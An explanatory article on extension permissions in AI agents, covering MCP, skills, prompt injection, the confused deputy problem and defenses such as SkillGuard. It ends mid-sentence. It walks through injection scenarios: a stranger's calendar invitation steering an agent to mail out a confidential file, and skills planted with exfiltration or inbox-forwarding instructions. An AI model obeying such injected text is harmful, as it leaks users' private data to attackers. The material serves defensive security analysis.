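# How permissions combine when many third-party extensions share one AI agent's context

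## Agents, extensions and the context they share

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the runtime, that runs the model in a loop. The model only produces text. The runtime carries out any actions written in that text, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending a message, and returns the results to the model. Many agents also accept extensions, which are third-party add-ons that supply more tools or instructions. All the extensions available to an agent in one session make up its installed set.

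An extension's declared permission is whatever its manifest, metadata or consent screen lists as allowed. Users usually approve these permissions one extension at a time, but the model generates each output from a single sequence of text, the context window, which includes text from every extension in use.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. Other agents differ in detail, but the basic steps are these:

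1. The runtime assembles a prompt. In Codex the prompt begins with a system message, the definitions of all available tools and a set of standing instructions. Details such as the working directory follow, and the user's request comes last.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either an answer for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. If the model wrote a call, the runtime executes it.
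4. The runtime appends the call and its output to the prompt and returns to step 2.

The cycle stops when the model writes an answer without making another call. A single request can take hundreds of calls. When the user replies, the earlier messages and calls are still in the prompt.

Codex resends its whole prompt on every round, and each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged. It keeps the earlier text unchanged mostly to save computation. OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier work only where the beginning of the new prompt matches the old one exactly, so an edit to earlier text forces them to recompute everything from the edit onward. In Bolin's example, when the user moves to another folder mid-conversation, Codex leaves the old message about the folder in place and adds a new one at the end. A runtime that deleted each tool's output once the model had used it would lose some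 of this reuse at every step.

Text eventually leaves the context window because the window has a maximum size. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the list of messages with a shorter one that preserves the gist. The exact wording of an old tool output may then be lost while some of its content remains in the shorter list.

### Kinds of extension and when their text arrives

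The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, and it may run on the user's machine or a remote one. The AI application, called the host in MCP, opens a separate connection to each server and asks for its list of tools. Each tool in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments.

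The host then merges the lists. The sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* loops over the servers and adds each one's tools to a single registry for the model. Codex similarly puts a weather tool from a user-configured server in the same list as the built-in tool for running shell commands. When the model writes a tool call, the host routes it to the right server and adds whatever the server returns to the conversation. A server can also change its tools during a session and notify the host, which typically fetches the new list.

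Loading every tool definition at the start uses many tokens, the word-pieces in which models process text. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* compares about 150,000 tokens for a large collection loaded at once with about 2,000 for the same collection loaded on demand. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, loads definitions on demand by default. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, it puts tool names and instructions from each server into the context when the session starts, and loads a tool's full schema only when the model needs that tool. An idle server therefore takes up little of the context, but its tool names and instructions are already there.

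One design principle in the Model Context Protocol specification is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host. This usefully limits what each server receives, but it does much less to limit what servers add to the shared context. The host combines what the servers send, so one server's output can sit beside another's in the prompt even if neither server can read the other's output.

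Skills are a looser format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and several dozen agent products have since adopted. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads in three stages. At startup, the runtime places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt. When a request seems to fit a description, that skill's full instructions enter the context. If those instructions refer to other files, the agent reads them as the task requires. Scripts are an exception, since the agent runs them without the model reading their code, and only the output enters the context.

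The model compares a request with a skill's description to determine whether the skill fits, without following a fixed rule. Because the skill's author writes the description, the author influences when the rest of the skill's text loads.

The word "plugin" has had two meanings. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 until April 2024, were typed interfaces to remote services, and OpenAI reviewed each one before publication. In Claude Code today, a plugin is a package that can bundle skills, MCP servers, subagents (helper agents with their own context) and hooks (actions, such as scripts, that the runtime triggers at set events). A hook normally adds to the context only if it returns output. A desktop extension packages a local MCP server so that a user can install it in a desktop application without setting it up by hand. Such packaging opens no new route into the context, but a user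 who clicks "install" once may be adding a tool description, a set of instructions and a stream of future outputs.

### How long the text stays

The output of an extension's tool call remains in the prompt after the call returns, and the model reads it again each time it writes something new. The extension's text therefore stays active after the tool has finished running, although its program is mostly inactive by then.

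In Claude Code, a skill's instructions can outlast the permission it grants. A skill can let the agent use certain tools without asking the user first, but this permission lapses when the user sends the next message. According to Anthropic's documentation, the skill's instructions enter the conversation as a single message and stay there across later turns. If the user deletes the skill's folder mid-conversation, the skill disappears from the menu, but the instructions already in the conversation remain.

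Even compaction does not reliably clear skills from the context. After summarizing a long conversation, Claude Code attaches the most recent copy of each skill it has used, up to the first 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 in total. It starts with the most recently used, so older skills may drop out. This helps a user in the middle of a long task, who wants the skill's guidance to last. But text loaded for one task can also still be in the prompt when the model writes a call to a different extension for a different task.

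### Prompt injection

Some of the text that reaches an agent comes from people the user has never dealt with, through web pages, shared documents or incoming messages. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats such text as an instruction. For example, if a user asks only for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction for AI agents to forward the reader's files to a certain address, the agent may forward them.

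The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the input can never become part of the command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), warned against taking the comparison too far, because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Both arrive in one stream, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. In the NCSC's words, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

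Developers have tried to supply the missing boundary with roles. The runtime marks each stretch of text as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool, and developers train the model to give some roles more weight. The runtime should mark a web page as tool text, which the model should consult but not obey. These marks are useful, but they are part of the same text the model reads, and it has to learn what they imply.

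*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) attributes many successful attacks to the model's confusion about which role a passage belongs to. Outside text written in the style of a model's own reasoning got three frontier safety models to comply with requests that had no other justification. The degree of confusion also predicted how often standard injections against agents succeeded. In earlier experiments, moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged. This could mean that the model misidentified the role, or that it identified the role correctly but gave it no weight. The newer result favors the first explanation for a good share of attacks.

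If that is right, a runtime cannot fix the problem by protecting the marks alone. Claude Code does protect them in some places. It escapes angle brackets in the descriptions of skills it downloads from a user's online account, so that the text cannot imitate the program's internal formatting. This stops forged marks but has no effect on a passage that merely sounds like the user or like the model's own reasoning.

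Extensions make this harder because much of their text is meant to guide the model. A tool's description is meant to influence when the model calls the tool. A skill consists almost entirely of instructions, and Li and colleagues point out that these enter the context with the same standing as system-prompt content and are not marked as untrusted. If the runtime told the model to treat everything from extensions as data, skills would be useless. The model therefore has to follow some of what extensions supply and disregard the rest, based only on the text itself.

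The user's own rules are in the same position. A standing instruction such as "never edit this file" is, in Anthropic's phrase, "a request, not a guarantee". Models don't follow every instruction they read. Li and colleagues note that models respond differently to identical attacks, and many injections fail, but each failure depends on the model judging that injection correctly at the time.

### A calendar, a file store and a mailbox

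Suppose a user has installed three extensions, each by a different author.

- The calendar extension reads the user's events, including invitations. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an invitation and write what they like in its description field.
- The files extension reads the user's private documents.
- The mail extension sends messages to any address.

Each manifest lists one permission: to read events, to read documents, to send mail. Assume that all three authors are honest and that their programs do exactly what the manifests list. (How far a runtime holds an extension to its manifest is a separate matter.)

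The user asks the agent to prepare for tomorrow's meetings and mail a short briefing to a colleague. The runtime puts the three tool descriptions and the request into the context. The model writes a call to the calendar extension, and the runtime appends the four invitations it returns. One is from a stranger and has several paragraphs in its description field. Next, the model writes a call to the files extension for notes on one of the meetings, and the runtime appends a confidential document. The model must then write a call to the mail extension, with an address and a message body.

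At that moment the prompt contains the user's request, text by three extension authors, a private document, and several paragraphs by a stranger who wrote none of the extensions and was given no permissions by the user. The model will read all of it before choosing the address and the message body.

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of skills. A backup skill copies the user's keys and cloud credentials into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site when it prepares a support bundle. A careful user could at least find that folder and separate the two skills. The calendar, files and mail extensions share only the context, with no common folder and no messages between them.

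The calendar extension itself can still do nothing but read events. What can the text it brought in now cause?

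## What a declared permission restricts

"This extension may only read the calendar" could mean that the extension's own program, with the credentials the user gave it, can fetch events and do nothing else. It could also mean that nothing beyond calendar reading will ever happen because of the extension. A manifest at best limits the program, though a user who clicks "approve" may well assume the broader promise. The stranger's invitation can have effects well outside the calendar even though the extension stays within its manifest.

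### Permission and authority

Access control researchers separated these two meanings long before language models. Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, uses "permission" for a direct right of access to a resource and "authority" for every effect a party can bring about, including by getting others to use their permissions. Suppose Alice can write to a file and Bob can only send her messages. Bob has no permission to write to the file, but if Alice copies everything he sends into it, he has the authority to change it.

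An administrator can read permissions off a list, but authority is harder to establish because it depends on how intermediaries behave. If Alice threw Bob's messages away, he would have the same permissions but no authority over the file.

With the three extensions, the model is in Alice's position. The stranger who sent the invitation has no permissions. But if the model treats a sentence in the invitation as an instruction and calls the mail extension, the stranger has caused a message to go out, even though every program involved has kept to its manifest. What the stranger can cause therefore depends on how the model responds, and is limited only by what the agent can do.

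Li and colleagues express the same gap for skills in set notation. Let A be the set of all actions open to the agent, such as file operations, network calls and starting other programs. Let D<sub>i</sub> be the part of A that skill *i* declares in its description and optional fields. The skills standard doesn't require D<sub>i</sub> to be complete or require a runtime to restrict the skill to it. The skill's instructions can therefore direct the agent to take any action in A, including the undeclared ones, A \ D<sub>i</sub>.

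The user reviews D<sub>i</sub> at installation but in effect grants A, a mismatch known as the consent gap. The approval also carries over to later sessions. It is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a version of its text, so it still applies if the author later rewrites the instructions. A runtime that prompts the user before individual calls gives them more chances to refuse, so the actual grant is often narrower than A.

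### Who writes the declaration and who enforces it

Extensions come with several kinds of declaration, which differ a lot in what happens when an extension exceeds them. This section also includes external limits, such as sandboxes, for comparison.

| Form | Who writes it | Who enforces it | What happens on violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowed-tools` field of a skill | The skill's author | Depends on the runtime | In Claude Code, an unlisted tool goes through the user's normal permission settings |
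| MCP tool annotations | The server's author | Nobody; the host may use them to decide when to ask the user | Nothing |
| Desktop extension manifest | The extension's author | The application uses it to install and start the server | Nothing, unless the operating system refuses the action |
| OAuth scopes | The service defines them, the client requests them and the user consents | The service that receives the token | The service refuses the request, and the client may ask for wider scopes |
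| Operating-system sandbox | The user, an administrator or the runtime's developer | The operating system | The operation fails |

Tool annotations are labels that an MCP server attaches to each tool to indicate whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. By default, hosts should assume the riskiest value for all four. A server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

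During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The reviewers decided to call every annotation a hint. Hints can still be useful to a company that runs its own servers, because it knows who wrote them. But according to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust every installed server equally. If such a client skips confirmation for read-only tools, a tool falsely marked read-only runs without the prompt that might have prevented the deletion.

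A desktop extension's manifest mainly specifies how to start the packaged MCP server, which tools it offers and which settings the user must fill in. The server runs as a local program and can have the same access to the machine as the user. Describing it as a calendar reader doesn't restrict what it can do, and researchers have used text in a calendar event to reach a tool that runs code locally.

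OAuth is the standard behind the consent screens where a user lets one program use their account at another service. The program receives a token with named scopes, such as reading a calendar, and the service checks the token on each request. If the calendar extension holds only a read token, text in an invitation cannot make it delete an event, because the calendar service will reject the request.

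A refusal may be temporary. According to WorkOS, which sells login and authorization software, the standard sequence in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is that the server returns an error for insufficient scope, the client obtains authorization for a wider scope, and the retry succeeds. Under the protocol's rules, the error lists the scopes needed, and the client should request these together with the ones it already holds. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, links this to long tasks that may need more privileges as new information arrives. Requesting the old and new scopes together keeps the client from losing access it still needs, but also means permissions tend to accumulate during a session.

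A scope also restricts only what the token's holder can request. The mail service can check that a token allows sending mail, but not which text in the agent's context led the model to write the message.

An operating-system sandbox confines a program to certain folders or network addresses, whatever its code attempts. A sandbox around one MCP server can enforce that server's limits, while a sandbox around the whole agent limits A for all extensions together. Whether a skill runs in a sandbox depends on the product. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the local user's full privileges in Claude Code unless the user turns on isolation. Even when a skill is sandboxed, it's difficult to judge whether the sandbox is tight enough, because the skill's author never had to list what the skill needs.

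Li and colleagues consider the discontinued ChatGPT plugins the only widely deployed extensions whose manifest limited their actions to a declared, reviewable set. The model could send a plugin only the requests listed in its manifest, but it could still call other tools in response to the plugin's answers.

### Why allowed-tools leaves other tools callable

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, defines `allowed-tools` as a list of tools "pre-approved to run", although the name suggests an exclusive list. In Claude Code, the field affects only whether the runtime must ask the user before executing a tool call. It doesn't limit which tools the model can call.

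Suppose a skill declares permission to read files and run commands for git, a program that tracks versions of files. When the skill is invoked, Claude Code allows these actions without asking until the user's next message. If the skill's instructions also direct the model to upload a file with some other command, the model can still call that command. The user's own permission settings then determine whether Claude Code asks the user, refuses, or runs the command because the user has already allowed commands of that kind. Declaring more permissions therefore lets the skill do more without asking, and omitting the declaration doesn't restrict what the model can call.

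Unlike `allowed-tools`, Claude Code's separate `disallowed-tools` field removes tools until the user's next message. The open standard has no equivalent. Users and organizations, rather than the skill's author, can also restrict the agent by writing deny rules, which block a tool across all skills.

By contrast, a skill's author also writes its `allowed-tools` list. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a skill can grant itself broad tool access, and advises users to review the field before running Claude Code in a repository that contains skills. Claude Code applies the field even when it runs non-interactively in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. An organization can make Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills and rely on centrally managed rules instead.

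Other runtimes treat `allowed-tools` differently. The standard permits this, since it marks the field as experimental, with support that may vary. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, cited this field when he called the specification "heavily under-specified". In Docker's agent, a skill that runs in a separate context inherits its parent's tools, and `allowed-tools` can restrict which ones, which is nearly the opposite of its effect in Claude Code.

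Anthropic has also changed how its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, treats `allowed-tools`. Earlier SDK documentation stated that the field had no effect there, and Li and colleagues reported the same. According to the current documentation, the field also applies to project and personal skills in the SDK, again as pre-approval. The same line in a skill can therefore loosen control in one runtime and tighten it in another.

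### What skills declare and what they can do

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared what skills declare with the abilities found in their files. They scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone uses. Their premise, which matches the distinction between permission and authority, is that installing a skill gives it authority to direct the agent but no privilege that the session lacked.

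In the study's static phase, a language model read every file in each skill and recorded which abilities it found evidence of, while simple automated checks looked for signs such as hard-coded passwords. In the runtime phase, an agent ran all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox while the researchers recorded processes, tool calls and network traffic. For most listings, a model from a different company then assessed the record. The runtime results cover ordinary skills too, because the researchers didn't choose skills for the sandbox by how suspicious they looked.

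About 70% of listings had at least one ability the study counted as elevated. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, which can give access to most other things on a computer. There was evidence that 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could use the network and 13% could access credentials. In 628 listings, a single skill combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

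The scanner flagged 5.4% of listings as malicious or suspicious. Among listings with high or critical exposure, 315 were flagged and 1,306 had a benign verdict. A marketplace that looks only for hostile authors would therefore miss most of the skills with broad reach.

Authors declared very little of this. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 used `allowed-tools` at all, about one in eight. The researchers compared these 770 declarations with the abilities found in the files:

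- 59% left out at least one kind of ability that the files showed.
- 39% listed at least one kind that the files didn't seem to need.
- 22% matched.

The first two groups overlap because 157 listings erred in both directions. The comparison excluded access to credentials and environment variables (settings that often hold passwords) because the field has no terms for them.

The field appeared in 17.7% of readable listings on ClawHub and 9.9% on skillsmp. But 88% of ClawHub's declarations understated what the skill could do, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

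Studies of phone apps and browser extensions had found the opposite pattern, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has a reason to request plenty, whereas a skill can use tools its author never listed.

"Understated" is a somewhat harsh word for this. Since the field is a list of pre-approvals, an author who leaves out shell commands may want the user to keep being asked about them. The omission misleads only a reader who takes the list for a full account of the skill. Listing too much does more direct harm because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. The 59% is therefore stronger evidence that the field works poorly as disclosure than that authors are careless.

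In the sandbox, the researchers recorded shell use for only about one listing in twelve, although half could use the shell. A low count is unsurprising because a single run exercises few of a skill's functions. But even this count may include the test agent's own activity. Most listings had no comparison run without the skill, and in the smaller group that did, the agent still used the shell.

The two phases also found different problems. Both found some risk in only 978 of the 3,339 listings where either did. The sandbox was better at showing data moving and effects spreading to other components, while reading the files was better at revealing instructions that went beyond the skill's task or third-party code that a single run did not reach.

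These numbers come from a scanner that Metano Labs, which employs three of the study's five authors, builds and operates. Nobody outside has evaluated it. Rescanning 89 listings reproduced the verdict 84% of the time, and a manual reading of 140 randomly chosen benign listings found no missed threats. That supports the finding that most skills with broad reach aren't malicious, but it doesn't check the comparison between declared and actual abilities.

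### SkillGuard

Nothing enforces skill declarations by default. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a system that uses hooks to enforce them in several existing agents. A hook can block a call outright, which a rule in a skill's text cannot do (Destefanis, *Authoring Agent Skills*, 2026).

Under SkillGuard, each skill has a manifest listing the abilities it needs. Each entry has an effect (allow, ask the user or deny) and may add conditions, such as staying within the working folder. When the runtime loads the skill, SkillGuard adds these entries to a policy for the session. It then handles each tool call as follows:

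1. The hook intercepts the call before the runtime executes it.
2. SkillGuard translates the call into a general ability, such as reading a file or posting to the web. The same manifest can therefore work with agents whose tools have different names.
3. It looks for an entry in the session's policy that covers this ability and whose conditions fit the call.
4. Depending on the result, it lets the call proceed, asks the user or blocks it.

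Shell commands need an extra step because one command can do many things. A helper agent with read-only access examines the command and any script it refers to, and infers what abilities they need. SkillGuard also checks those abilities against the policy, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

In one test of SkillGuard, an attacker had inserted an instruction into a skill for editing Word documents. The instruction was to run a "backup" script that would have sent the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest covered reading files but not posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

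Pan and colleagues describe SkillGuard as governing both how a skill influences the context and what actions it causes. Its control over the context is fairly limited. A manifest can cover loading outside content, so SkillGuard can keep some text out, but once text has entered the context, SkillGuard has no further control until the model writes another call.

The evaluation used 50 skills, each in a safe version and in versions with an added malicious instruction. The added instructions were either "contextual", meaning they blended in with the skill's normal steps, or "obvious". Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction.

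| Agent and model | Contextual, without → with SkillGuard | Obvious, without → with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% |

SkillGuard thus stopped somewhat under half of the contextual attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and about half of the obvious ones. Claude Code already had a low attack success rate without SkillGuard, partly because it often refused suspicious instructions and partly because it failed to finish some complex tasks. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6% overall. The whole drop came from Codex, which fell from 97.6% to 78.0%, probably because some manifests lacked abilities it needed. SkillGuard also increased token use by about 25%.

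Results in real use could be better or worse. The researchers automatically approved every request that a manifest covered, while a real user might have refused some of them. But they also wrote accurate manifests for safe skills before the attack, whereas a malicious author who writes the manifest can declare web access from the start and give a plausible reason for it.

Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill legitimately had. In one attack on an email skill, the injected instruction was to forward every message in the inbox to another address "for monitoring". The skill's manifest already covered the permissions needed to send email, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking the forwarding. In another, the instruction was to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which requires only ordinary editing permissions. The researchers suggest finer limits, such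 as listing which web addresses a skill may contact. Such limits could help with the forwarding, but they wouldn't prevent the word replacement.

Each SkillGuard entry also concerns a single ability, and the published syntax can't express a rule that combines them, such as "the agent may send mail only if it has not read private documents". The whole session shares one policy, which merges general defaults, the manifests of all loaded skills and any approvals from the user. An entry can record which skill it came from, but the check described in the paper depends on whether the session's policy covers the call, not on which skill's text prompted it.

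If the calendar, files and mail extensions were skills with accurate manifests, the session's policy would cover reading events, reading documents and sending mail. Suppose the stranger's invitation then led the model to mail the confidential document to an outside address. Each call would match an entry in the policy, so SkillGuard would allow the message to be sent unless the mail entry required the user's confirmation.

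## Ambient authority and the confused deputy

If the stranger's invitation leads the model to mail out the confidential document, the stranger has in effect used the agent's permissions. Security researchers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. The name comes from a 1970s incident in which a compiler destroyed a company's billing records.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper from 1988, recounted the incident with some inessential details changed. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, was in a directory called SYSX. It drew its permissions from two places:

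- Each user who ran the compiler lent it their own permissions. The user could name a file for optional debugging output, and the compiler would write to that file.
- Tymshare had given the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. It needed this to record which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT.

SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. The accident then took four steps:

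1. A user who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license, and allowed the request.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considered possible fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse every name in SYSX either, since someone with legitimate access might want output in that directory. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct at first but became wrong when Tymshare added the license, even though nobody had changed the code.

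Hardy wrote that the compiler had permissions from two sources and "no way to keep them apart". It should have used the license to write statistics and the user's permissions to write debugging output, but a request to open a file could not specify which to use. The operating system approved the request if any of the compiler's permissions allowed it.

Tymshare first added a "switch hats" system call, which let a program choose one of its two sets of permissions before making a request. With the user's permissions, the request to open BILL would have failed. However, some programs soon needed more than two sets, and some permissions had nothing to do with files.

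### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Miller later distinguished permission from authority, and "authority" here is close to what he then called permission. The paper compares ambient authority to a door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through, so nobody has to choose a key.

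By their test, authority is ambient if a program can access something without selecting which permission to use. On Unix, a program opens a file by giving the file's name and the operation it wants. It presents no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. The compiler's license was ambient in the same way.

The agent with the calendar, files and mail extensions also has ambient authority. When the model writes a call to the mail extension, the call contains the tool's name, an address and a message body, but not which permission the model is relying on or for whom it is acting. The runtime and the extension supply the credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client that uses authorization over HTTP to attach its access token to every request, and states that a local server that communicates over standard input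 and output should take its credentials from its environment. In both cases, the credential is the same whether the user's request or the stranger's invitation prompted the call.

Authority is ambient between the model and the runtime, where the action is chosen, but not at the next step, because the mail service receives a token.

The model is worse off than Hardy's compiler in one respect, because it has no dependable record of who asked for what. The compiler's code kept the user's file name separate from the built-in name of the statistics file, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system about the difference. A "switch hats" call would help the model less, because the model would choose which authority to use and the invitation could influence that choice.

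### Why misleading the agent pays

Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together, but they are different. Prompt injection is a way to mislead the agent. In the confused deputy problem, an attacker gains by misleading the agent because the agent can do things the attacker can't.

A confused deputy and a prompt injection can each occur without the other. The user in Hardy's example injected no instruction. The file name was an ordinary argument, and the compiler used it as one. Instructions in a web page might cause a model with no tools to write a misleading summary. The injection succeeds, but the page's author gains no use of anyone's permissions.

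The two problems also have different remedies. Training a model to ignore injected instructions makes it harder to mislead, and removing permissions reduces what an attacker can gain by misleading it. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents that pass work to one another, traces the root cause to permissions, specifically to "delegation without attenuation", in which a subtask receives more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long.

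"Root cause" is debatable, since the stranger's attack needs both a model that follows the invitation's instructions and an agent that can send mail. Without the mail permission, the worst result might be a poor briefing. The better argument for working on permissions is that a runtime can reliably withhold them, whereas the NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix.

### Three problems with one name

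Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for at least three situations:

- **A user reaches data through an agent with wider rights.** A company's assistant can query the personnel database. An employee who has no access to that database asks the assistant for everyone's salary, and it answers.
- **One extension's text triggers another extension's tool.** The invitation that arrives through the calendar extension leads the model to use the mail extension.
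- **A server acts for a caller it hasn't identified.** A server stores one user's login to a chat service. Another program sends the server a request, and the server carries it out with the stored login.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, gave a formal definition that fits only the salary request. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. When an agent's action accesses some target, a confused deputy attack occurs if

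(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. The employee lacks access to the personnel database and the assistant has it, so both conditions hold.

The invitation case doesn't meet the first condition, because the user who started the task may read the documents and send mail, so the user's rights match the agent's. The party without permission is the stranger, whom the definition doesn't mention. The definition also excludes a server with an unidentified caller, because it requires an authenticated user. Siu and colleagues limit their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user, and acknowledge that it doesn't fully cover delegation or several parties with different rights.

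They classify the invitation as indirect prompt injection instead, which they define as an agent following an instruction from an unauthenticated source and taking an action that doesn't serve the user's task. With extensions, whether an attack meets this definition depends largely on what counts as the source. In their example of a cooking assistant, the user's pantry database is an authenticated source and a recipe blog isn't. A calendar the user has logged in to resembles the pantry database, but the stranger's paragraph inside it resembles the blog. If the runtime attributes that paragraph to the calendar, the attack no longer meets their definition of injection, although the action still fails their separate check that it serves the task.

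Their framework is also inconsistent about a subtler case. Suppose a recipe page contains "use payment method ending in 9876" and the cooking assistant pays with that card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. But their combined formula permits following instructions from unauthenticated sources whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would permit the payment. It could also permit an extension's text to steer a legitimate purchase toward the shop its author prefers.

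*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy more broadly, as a case in which a party U lacks a privilege, a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D uses the privilege as a consequence. This covers the calendar attack if the stranger can be U and the invitation counts as a request. But the definition is too broad, because it would also cover normal use of Hardy's compiler. Whenever a user ran the compiler, it wrote to STAT as a consequence of the user's command, and the user presumably couldn't write to that file. The formula of Siu and colleagues has the same problem.

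Neither formula includes purpose. Miller and colleagues call a deputy confused when someone manipulates it into using its authority inappropriately, and they say the compiler erred by writing to BILL "for the wrong purpose". A list of who may access what doesn't record purpose. This may partly explain Miller's observation, in the mailing-list post *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019), that most formal models of access control can't express the problem. He also knew of no automated way to find likely cases.

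Other papers use a looser definition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls an agent a confused deputy whenever injected content manipulates it into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. This definition covers the calendar attack. The term also appears in the subtitle of *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks.

### Servers that can't tell callers apart

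In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often MCP servers act for unidentified callers, a flaw they named caller identity confusion. Their analyzer traces the code from an incoming tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. It then looks for an authorization check that applies to that particular call. When the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, they ran the server and tried the call.

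Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had the flaw. The researchers sorted these into overlapping groups:

- 1,279 had no authorization check.
- 242 checked once, stored the result and reused it for later calls.
- 1,639 did some checking at run time but relied on shared state in memory or applied the checks inconsistently.

The same breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither category. Excluding those 737, the share with the flaw would be about 53%. Popular servers didn't seem to be safer, since only about a third of those with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site, were secure.

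One of the affected servers connects agents to Slack, a workplace chat service. It logs in once at startup with a powerful token, then uses that login for every tool call. Anyone who can reach the server can read and post messages without seeing the token, and the requests look legitimate to Slack.

The condition "anyone who can reach the server" matters because a local server that communicates through standard input and output normally accepts calls only from the program that started it. The protocol's guidance recommends this arrangement for limiting access. Huang and colleagues used a proxy to test local and networked servers in the same way, so the 46.4% measures how many servers lack a proper check. The share that outsiders can exploit is probably much smaller. In a separate, preliminary look at 87 widely used MCP projects, they found eight with authentication flaws that could let attackers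 run commands remotely.

Huang and colleagues attribute the flaw to the people who write servers, not to the protocol's specification. The July 2026 revision has strict rules for servers that use its authorization scheme:

- When a client requests a token, it must name the server the token is for. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server.
- The client must send the token with every HTTP request, even if an earlier request succeeded.
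- A server that calls another service needs a separate token for that service. It must not pass on the one it received from the client. The protocol had already banned this practice, known as token passthrough, by Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025).
- Some servers issue an identifier for stored state, such as a shopping cart, and receive it back as a tool argument. They must not treat possession of that identifier as proof of who is calling.

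However, the authorization scheme is optional, and local servers that use standard input and output are told not to follow it. So a server with no authorization can comply with the protocol.

The protocol's own documents use "confused deputy" for a narrower attack. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy server that connects many clients to an outside service but identifies itself to that service with a single fixed ID. When a user first approves the proxy, the service records the approval in a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that can be exchanged for access. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the proxy to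 get the user's consent for each client separately.

All these rules concern which program is calling, so a mail server that followed them all would still accept the call in the calendar attack.

### Capability tokens

Hardy's own remedy was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability token is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. With such tokens, the compiler would have worked as follows:

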